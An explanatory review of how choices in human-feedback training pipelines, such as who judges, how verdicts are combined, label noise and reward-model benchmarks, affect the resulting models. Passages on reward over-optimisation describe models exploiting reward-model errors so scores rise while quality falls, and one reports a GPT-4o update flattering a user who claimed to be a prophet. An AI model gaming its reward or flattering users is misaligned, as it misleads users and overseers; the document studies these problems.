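# How implementation choices in human feedback pipelines affect alignment outcomes

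## What is a human feedback pipeline, and which choices does it leave open?

Companies train AI chatbots in stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it good at answering questions. Developers then adjust the model in a phase called post-training. One of the main post-training methods uses people's opinions of the model's own responses. These people, called judges, read the responses and say which is better, and developers turn many thousands of their judgments into a training signal. A human feedback pipeline is the whole process of choosing the judges and the questions they answer, collecting and combining their judgments, and training a model on the result.

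The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still organises the subject around that recipe, although post-training now also uses other methods. One of these rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example on a mathematical problem. Human feedback remains useful for judgements that a program cannot make, such as whether a reply is tactful or a summary leaves out the important part.

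### One prompt, two responses

The pipeline begins by training a model to imitate answers written by people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained its model on the resulting dataset, which held about 13,000 prompts. The trained model can hold a conversation and is the reference point for the later steps.

A judge then compares the models' responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The judge preferred the Ramaphosa response. The prompt, the preferred response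 and the rejected response go into the training data as a triple.

The triple does not record why the judge preferred one response. The Ramaphosa response is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious, and a model trained on this one record could learn to favor any of these features. Many records on varied prompts help to separate them. But if most judges are biased toward long answers, more records of the same kind will only strengthen the model's preference for length.

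A developer may show the same pair to several judges, who may disagree. Suppose that three out of four prefer the Ramaphosa response. The developer can keep all four verdicts as separate records or store the majority's choice as a single win, and this choice is called the aggregation rule. Judges can also rank more than two responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine at a time, because a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36.

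### From comparisons to scores

The developers next train a reward model, which predicts how a judge would score a response. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. No judge ever supplied such a number, only choices between responses, so something has to connect the two. That link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, it gives the probability that a judge prefers $A$:

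$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer's chance is about 73%, with a gap of 2 about 88%, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. A reward model's score has no absolute meaning, and developers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

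Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred response 1 point lower. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

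If the developer keeps all four judges' verdicts from the example, the loss is smallest when the predicted preference is 75%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1. If the developer aggregates the verdicts and stores only the majority's win, a wider gap always lowers the loss on that record, so training pushes the predicted preference towards 100% even though the judges disagreed. Even with all the verdicts kept, the formula assumes one underlying score per response and treats disagreement as noise around that score, although two judges may want different things.

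### Training the model against the scores

In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person reads these responses. A quirk in the judges' verdicts that the reward model has absorbed can therefore affect every one of them. Developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, so that training maximises

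$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$'s probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is used because a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those the judges saw. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's responses and repeat the process.

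Training on human feedback can have a large effect. In OpenAI's tests, judges preferred responses from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, the same-size model without this training, 85% of the time. They even preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full-size GPT-3.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without a separate reward model. It starts from the penalised objective above, whose best solution has a known form: the ideal model gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula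 uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the model's own probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than existing methods at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. It removes a stage of training but uses the same preference pairs, which depend on all the same decisions.

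### Why more optimisation can make responses worse

A reward model estimates what judges would say, and its estimates contain errors. Reward over-optimisation occurs when training pushes so hard for high scores that the language model exploits those errors, so its score keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained much smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimised language models against these. Quality, as scored by the large model, rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning it followed the curve $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from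 the initial language model and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength). For a given $\alpha$, a larger $\beta$ means that quality peaks at a smaller $d$.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did hardly better than chance. In this set-up, the penalty for moving away from the reference model had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Developers cannot always enlarge the reward model, since they usually build it from an existing pretrained model, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out. Leaving out the reward model does not prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that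 the same curve fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the stand-in judge always chose the response it scored higher, without the inconsistency or fatigue that can affect people. The results therefore show the effects of too little data or too small a reward model, but not the added effects of careless or biased judges.

### How often judges agree

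The usual first check on a set of judges is their agreement rate, or how often two of them give the same answer to the same question. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The reward models had similar accuracy, correctly predicting 72.4% of the verdicts of judges they had learned from and 69.6% of the verdicts of judges they had not.

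Agreement rates mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two judges each mark 100 responses as harmful or harmless:

| | Judge B: harmful | Judge B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Judge A: harmless | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 responses out of 100, which looks excellent. But each judge calls 90% of the responses harmless, so two people who assigned the labels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

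$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When judges choose between two responses, chance agreement is about 50% if each judge picks either side equally often. On that assumption, the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, nearly the same as the kappa for the 90% agreement in the table.

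Neither number measures whether the judges are right. Two judges who always choose the longer response agree perfectly, and a model trained on their verdicts will write needlessly long responses. Low agreement is also ambiguous, since it can come from carelessness, a vague question or a real difference in values.

### What counts as an alignment outcome

"Alignment" has no settled definition. Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, but they found each property hard to measure. A helpful model does what the user wants, but the judges had not written the prompts and had to guess what the users intended. Measuring honesty would require knowing what a model believes, so the researchers measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether its statements are correct and whether it invents facts. InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of cases where the answer should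 have come only from the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. For harmlessness, the researchers first asked judges whether a response was potentially harmful. Answering that required too much speculation about how people would use the text, so they asked about specific content instead, such as violence or the denigration of a protected group.

Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict. OpenAI told its judges to put helpfulness first during training when a user asked for something dangerous, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

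Judges may also enjoy responses that agree with them, which can lead to flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Lambert describes how, after an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o responded with admiration to a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Another question is whose values the model reflects. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT follows the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

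### The choices left open

The recipe fixes the order of the steps and, in outline, the mathematics. It leaves much else to the developer, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that working out such details in advance would speed up safety research. Six implementation choices stand out, in the order in which a developer meets them:

1. Who the judges are: a model that learned from doctors' verdicts may give sounder medical answers than one that learned from people who cannot spot a confident error.
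2. How the developer trains and checks them: judges who have practised on worked examples may hold to a written standard where others would follow their own taste, and the finished model will tend to follow whichever they used.
3. What the judges answer: "which response is better?" lets charm make up for a mistake, while a separate question about false statements could produce a model that makes fewer of them.
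4. How the developer combines conflicting answers: a majority vote discards the minority's verdicts, so the model can end up more one-sided than the group that judged it.
5. What assistance the judges have: a search engine, or a list of possible flaws from another model, may help them catch plausible falsehoods that would otherwise earn a high score and become more common.
6. Whether an AI judge replaces some or all of them: its verdicts are cheap and consistent, but a consistent bias, such as favouring text that resembles its own, would pass into the finished model in the same consistent way.

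The choices also depend on one another. Judges who could not give a sound overall verdict may be able to answer a narrower question, and a tool that helps an expert may mislead a novice. Researchers who vary one choice in an experiment therefore learn its effect only under the settings they used for the others.

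## How can one tell whether a choice in the pipeline matters?

Suppose a developer rewrites the instructions for its judges and wants to know whether the new version is better. The easiest check is to have several people answer the same questions under the old and new instructions, then compare how often they agree. The developer can also train a reward model on each set of judgments and count how often each model picks the better response from pairs where the better one is already known. Or it can run the whole pipeline twice and compare the two finished models, which measures the downstream outcome.

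The downstream outcome matters most because users interact only with the finished model. It is also by far the most expensive to measure. Each comparison takes at least two training runs, and a single pair may mislead because the same recipe with a different random seed produces a somewhat different model. Agreement and reward model accuracy are useful substitutes only if they predict the downstream outcome. Agreement is a poor substitute because judges can share a bias. Reward model accuracy is more promising, and several groups have tested whether it predicts the outcome.

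### How benchmarks grade a reward model

RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used test for reward models. Each question has a prompt, a good response and a worse one. A reward model is correct if it scores the good response higher, so guessing earns 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor. Earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from developers' tests of finished models, so a correlation between the two sets of results could come from the shared prompts. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in the new benchmark are real users' questions that had not appeared in such tests. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

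The benchmark's questions cover factual accuracy, exact instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, keeping to the topic, and ties. A tie is a question with several equally good answers, like "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same and put both above any wrong answer. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original. The best model averaged 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on exact instructions.

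### Why a gain can vanish before the end

Malik and colleagues then checked whether reward models with higher benchmark scores lead to better responses. One of their two tests used best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses to a prompt (here 16) and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no training. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores and the quality of the picked responses had a correlation of 0.87.

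The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, using each of 17 reward models separately. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models gave weak results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60, provided they were well matched to the model being trained. Improving a reward model by almost 19 points within that range would therefore have made almost no difference to the finished model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which came from a different base model or had learned from a different mix of prompts, did much worse.

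Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to choose among responses from an unchanged policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike those it was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a toy problem where the true reward is known. The reward model was accurate at first but became less accurate as the policy changed, so the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model, with more weight on the samples most relevant to the current policy, brought the result close to the best possible in three rounds.

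Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that some wrong rankings do no harm in reinforcement learning and a few help it. Measures that weight errors by their harm usually predicted the finished model's quality better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also found weak correlations for reward models meant to match individual users' tastes. It compared three benchmarks' rankings of these reward models with how well the models trained on them with PPO performed. The rank correlations were 0.37, 0.14 and 0.03, where 1 means the same order.

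Reward model quality can still matter. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with PPO against four reward models of similar size. Human judges then compared each trained model's responses with the human-preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on a cleaned HH-RLHF test set | Finished model wins | Finished model loses |
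|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 59.2% | 46.3% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 66.0% | 70.2% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 64.0% | 72.0% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 74.7% | 78.2% | 80% | 2% |

Of the four reward models, Beaver scored lowest on RewardBench and produced the worst finished model, while Starling scored highest and produced the best. Between them, RewardBench ranked Ziya above Pythia, although Pythia produced a far better model. The rewards given during training were no guide to the outcome, since Beaver gave the highest and Starling the lowest. With only four reward models, the table supports only a loose link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the finished model.

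### What wrong labels do to the finished model

A more direct approach is to add a known amount of error to the judgments and measure its effect on the final model. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this for summarising and dialogue in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses, and the researchers labelled each pair according to those scores, but made a chosen share of the labels wrong. They then trained the language model on these labels with DPO and measured its win rate, which is how often the reward model scored its new responses above those of the version before DPO.

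When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by another 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat its starting point more than half the time. Training made the model worse only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. These error rates are realistic, since Gao, Alon and Metzler found from earlier estimates that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in practice disagree with a more trusted standard.

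The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain this tolerance. Assume that every careful judge would prefer response $A$, but that a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong at random. The recorded preference for $A$ is then $1-\eta$, and the score gap that fits it best is

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

The gap is 2.2 when 10% of labels are wrong, 1.4 at 20%, 0.4 at 40%, and zero at 50%. Below 50%, random errors shrink the gap, but the better response still ranks higher, and a reward model can learn the correct order with enough data. Near 50%, the gap is so small that chance patterns in the data can hide it, which probably explains the steep fall.

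Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use this relation to undo the shrinkage. With $\Delta$ the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, they replace the usual loss with

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

If $a=0$, this is the ordinary loss, which gives the biggest updates to pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label. The new loss nearly ignores these pairs, many of which are mislabelled. Developers rarely know $\eta$, but Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution remains the best when $\eta$ is overestimated. However, the derivation treats every minority verdict as a mistake, so the loss does not suit questions on which judges disagree for good reason.

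Both the experiment and the formula concern errors that don't consistently favor one kind of answer. Gao, Alon and Metzler tried three kinds of error: labels flipped at random, more frequent mistakes on close calls, and random distortions of each response's score. All three did similar harm at the same error rate. None of them imitates judges who share a preference for long or flattering answers, and extra data does not average out the errors such judges make. Results on random noise are therefore weak evidence of how much biased judgments would hurt.

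How serious label noise looks also depends on the stage at which it is measured. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench when 25% of its training labels were random, close to its score with clean labels, and 0.757 when 50% were random. Random labels are a milder form of noise than flipping the same share, because some are correct by chance. These scores measure only the reward model, and the finished model may be more or less sensitive to the noise.

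Real datasets contain both mistakes and genuine differences of opinion, and two groups have tried to clean them. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the HH-RLHF pairs again, and it preferred the originally rejected response in about 27% of the training pairs. Two models trained with DPO on the cleaned data scored higher than the same models trained on the original. *RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar gain after reversing the labels that a model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a summarising dataset. An AI model scored the responses in Liu's DPO test, so some of that gain may only reflect preferences that AI models share.

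### Four choices in one study

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used one set of human judgments to measure how several choices affected the finished model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the survey platform Prolific. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. An "uncensored" model, one without safety training, wrote the responses to prompts that all concerned gender. Sometimes it was instructed to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

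An average of 3.1 judges rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they gave differing ratings in 85.3% of cases. Some of the disagreement was related to gender and race. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, meaning how well a response recognises the user's feelings.

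Ali and colleagues used these ratings to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, most of them also uncensored. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' responses, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers pooled the results across the seven models.

Each model was trained on one group's ratings, with the same number of ratings for each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Conservative and Black participants had given the responses higher marks for emotional awareness than liberal and white participants did. More generous raters may have let more responses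 pass, or GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to that of white liberals. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Training on five-point toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for two-point ratings. The researchers collected all the ratings on the five-point scale, then merged categories to make the coarser scales, dropping neutral ratings for the two-point version. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by discarding detail, not how people would answer a simpler question or choose between two responses.

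The comparison of ways to handle disagreement among judges produced the study's widest spread. The label counts below are calculated from the published totals. The last count is approximate because it uses the average share of responses on which all judges agreed.

| Treatment of the ratings | Toxicity labels left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
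| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one judge's rating at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full consensus | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Data volume is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. The consensus condition had roughly a twentieth as many labels as the full set, and a model trained on so few examples may barely change.

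The voting rule explains why averaging did so much better than majority vote with the same number of labels. With about three judges and five possible ratings, the judges will often all choose different numbers, or two judges will disagree. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, which reduces a majority vote to one judge's opinion, and majority voting and using a single judge did have similar results. The average of 1, 2 and 5 is about 3, which reflects all three ratings, while a random tie-break might return the 5. The result is evidence against majority voting with two or three judges on a five-point scale, but much weaker evidence against a vote among ten judges on a yes-or-no question.

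A bigger gap is how the ratings became training data. DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, but participants rated responses individually. Ali and colleagues say they treated the higher-rated response as the preferred one, but not which responses they paired, how they handled ties, or how many pairs each condition contained. Merging a five-point scale into two points creates more ties, so the coarser scales may have lost pairs as well as detail.

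The fourth experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to a prompt and rewards those above the group's average. When training targeted toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO lowered toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. GRPO needs a score for each new response the model writes, and no participant had rated those responses. The published formulas take a human rating as input, but the paper doesn't explain how a new response gets one, so the gap may be due as much to how new responses were scored as to the algorithm.

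DPO aimed only at emotional awareness also cut toxicity by about 0.15, nearly as much as majority-vote training on toxicity itself. Much of the benefit may therefore be a general shift away from crude answers, regardless of which quality the judges rated. The starting models were uncensored and the prompts provocative, which left more room for such a shift than a model with ordinary safety training would have.

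The outcome measure has limits too. Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time, a small check for a study whose smaller effects are a few hundredths of a point. The researchers did not measure the finished models' helpfulness, so a model that answered every question with a bland evasion could have scored well on toxicity. A low toxicity score also does not show that a model reflects the people who disagreed, which was the reason for keeping their ratings. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to ask the participants.

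### Feedback choices against the training algorithm

Developers can spend their limited time on better judgments or on a better algorithm. In the study by Ali and colleagues, the algorithm made the larger difference. Toxicity differed by 0.139 between DPO and GRPO, by 0.084 between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote, by 0.044 between five-point and two-point scales, and by 0.035 between women's and men's ratings. This ranking depends on one weak GRPO result.

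Other evidence suggests that the data matters. Malik and colleagues ran only PPO and compared the results with a released model that its developers had trained with DPO on the same preference data. The DPO model scored 60.3, the best PPO run scored higher, and most PPO runs with suitable reward models scored close to 60.3. Both methods gained about six points over the starting model, so the choice between them mattered less than having sound preference data and a suitable reward model. They also cite a 2024 comparison of the two algorithms by Ivison and colleagues, which found that reward models of differing accuracy gave similar results under PPO.

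*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) measured how often the trained model ranked the preferred response above the rejected one. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy on this measure from 63.6% to 55.2%, a loss of 8.4 points. A version of DPO built to resist noise scored 2.6 points higher than ordinary DPO on the original labels and 3.6 points higher on the flipped ones, recovering less than half of the loss. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that stronger penalties for moving away from the starting model did not make up for noise and sometimes made results worse. Dropping the least certain pairs from the data did help against some kinds of noise.

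Flipping 40% of the labels is a large change, and few developers would choose between two pipelines that differ so much. The size of an effect depends on how far the experimenter moves each setting, so these studies cannot show that data generally matters more than algorithms. They do make it doubtful that a clever loss function can make up for poor judgments.

Choices about feedback and choices about training also interact. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews training on answers that a program can check. It reports that when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, one 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed. In a further experiment, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, and restoring a limit on how far each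 update can move the model recovered about 6 of the lost points. These experiments did not use human preferences, but the same caution applies to experiments on human judges. If such an experiment uses one model and one untuned algorithm, it may credit the judges with an effect of the training set-up.

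## Who should judge the responses?

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of training an assistant on human comparisons of responses. OpenAI looked for judges who agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic looked for people who wrote well and let them apply their own ideas of a good response.

### Two hiring policies

At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate labellers in four ways. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several responses to the same prompt. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on both tasks. Candidates also replied to prompts that called for tact, and the researchers graded these replies out of 7, with 6 as a rough pass mark. Finally, because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, candidates instead listed the topics and cultural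 groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI used only about 40 contractors so that researchers could work closely with them and settle difficult cases in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35 and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia, so the group did not represent the public. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result was also shaped by their own preferences, because they wrote the contractors' instructions, and by those of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts.

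*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's method. The researchers recruited US workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. About 20 of them produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read those workers' conversations and kept working with the ones whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter workers based on label agreement. They guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations would also judge well, and writing was easier to check than judgment. Workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make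 the dataset as valuable as a smaller, more heavily filtered one.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic later compared their own verdicts with the workers' on about 320 pairs and found 63% agreement, which they called poor. That is a kappa of 0.26, by the same calculation that gave 0.45 for the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI measured agreement among contractors, while Anthropic measured agreement between workers and researchers, on different prompts and responses. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their 320 pairs were unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set. OpenAI's figures also don't show that screening raised agreement, since its unscreened judges agreed with each other more often (77%) than the screened ones did.

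The workers' judgments were useful even though their agreement with the researchers was low. Bai and colleagues tested a reward model trained on these judgments on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It picked the better response 86% of the time, while people had averaged 75% on the same set. In three cases it was confidently wrong, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. One of the polished answers, about American presidential elections, gave the number of electors as 270, when there are 538. These errors may have come from workers checking too few facts. Bai and colleagues had not expected them to check many, and the workers often preferred responses containing broken web links. Another possible cause is that people wrote the test answers, while the reward model was trained only on text written by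 models.

### What a judge is there to supply

The two policies make sense as answers to different questions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that a judge can play: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, judges answer as the developer would if the developer had time to read every response. When a judge's answer differs from the developer's, the judge has made a mistake, and the developer can overrule the judge.

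In the evidence role, judges know something the developer does not. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's view, such as which words its members find offensive. The developer has a reason to change the model even when the judges' answer is unwelcome, just as a doctor has a reason to act on an unexpected test result.

In the authority role, judges' decisions count because of who the judges are, whether or not they know more than anyone else. Coyne does not think a lone contractor has this standing. A group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to follow its decisions. Such a group, which Coyne compares to a small legislature, can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer.

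Each role calls for different people, different wording and different checks:

| Role | Whom to choose | A question that fits | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Agreement with the developer's answers, and with other judges |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement among judges |
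| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither kind of agreement, since members of a community differ |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither kind of agreement |

Coyne classes OpenAI's policy as extension and Anthropic's as evidence. On this reading, OpenAI was right to test whether its judges agreed with its researchers. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate matters less, because its judges were not meant to copy the researchers.

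Developers cause problems when they recruit people for one role but screen them for another. Suppose a company assembles a panel to represent a country, and 30% of the panel find a certain kind of joke offensive, but the company's staff do not. If the company removes panel members who often disagree with its staff, it will remove mostly people from that 30%, and the remaining panel will roughly reflect the staff's own opinion. Coyne points to a further harm if the company then tells the public that a representative panel made the decision, because responsibility for the model's behaviour appears to shift to the panel while the company keeps control.

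Filtering ratings by agreement between judges is common. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated responses, collected up to five sets of ratings for each sample from about 1,000 judges in the United States. It kept the three sets that agreed most and removed judges who often disagreed with others. The final dataset excludes about half of all the ratings. This is a reasonable way to catch careless work on questions with a right answer, but on questions of taste or offence it removes minority views.

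Some of these roles can be combined. Extension and evidence can go together when a developer wants the model to be accurate, because it can then pursue its own wishes by hiring people who know the facts. Evidence and authority can also go together, as in a court, where people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how the court chose the jurors. Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible, because a panel picked for agreeing with the developer has no independent standing.

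Coyne's criticisms of Anthropic and OpenAI are milder and not always convincing. Coyne argues that Anthropic's online chat channel with its workers diluted their independent judgment, but Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to discuss pay and report problems. Coyne also argues that OpenAI's contractors could not know whose idea of "helpful, truthful, and harmless" to apply. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations defined each word with examples, though a contractor could still be unsure whose view to take on a hard case. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain low agreement rates. The argument is based on published descriptions of pipelines, and Coyne calls for experiments on how much such design choices change what judges do.

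### Do specialists make better judges?

Chatbots now answer questions that most people cannot check, such as those about organic chemistry or a fault in a large program. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons for Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* from more than 6,400 judges in 77 countries and regions. Judges needed no special qualifications for general prompts, but they needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics prompts, work experience as software engineers for programming prompts, and fluency in the language for prompts in 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair and gave a short written reason. They could search the internet but could not use AI tools.

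The judges' agreement looks very high, with a weighted kappa (which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones) between 0.86 and 0.90. This is partly because Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. The general judges reached 0.896 and the science specialists 0.894, so expertise made no difference on this measure.

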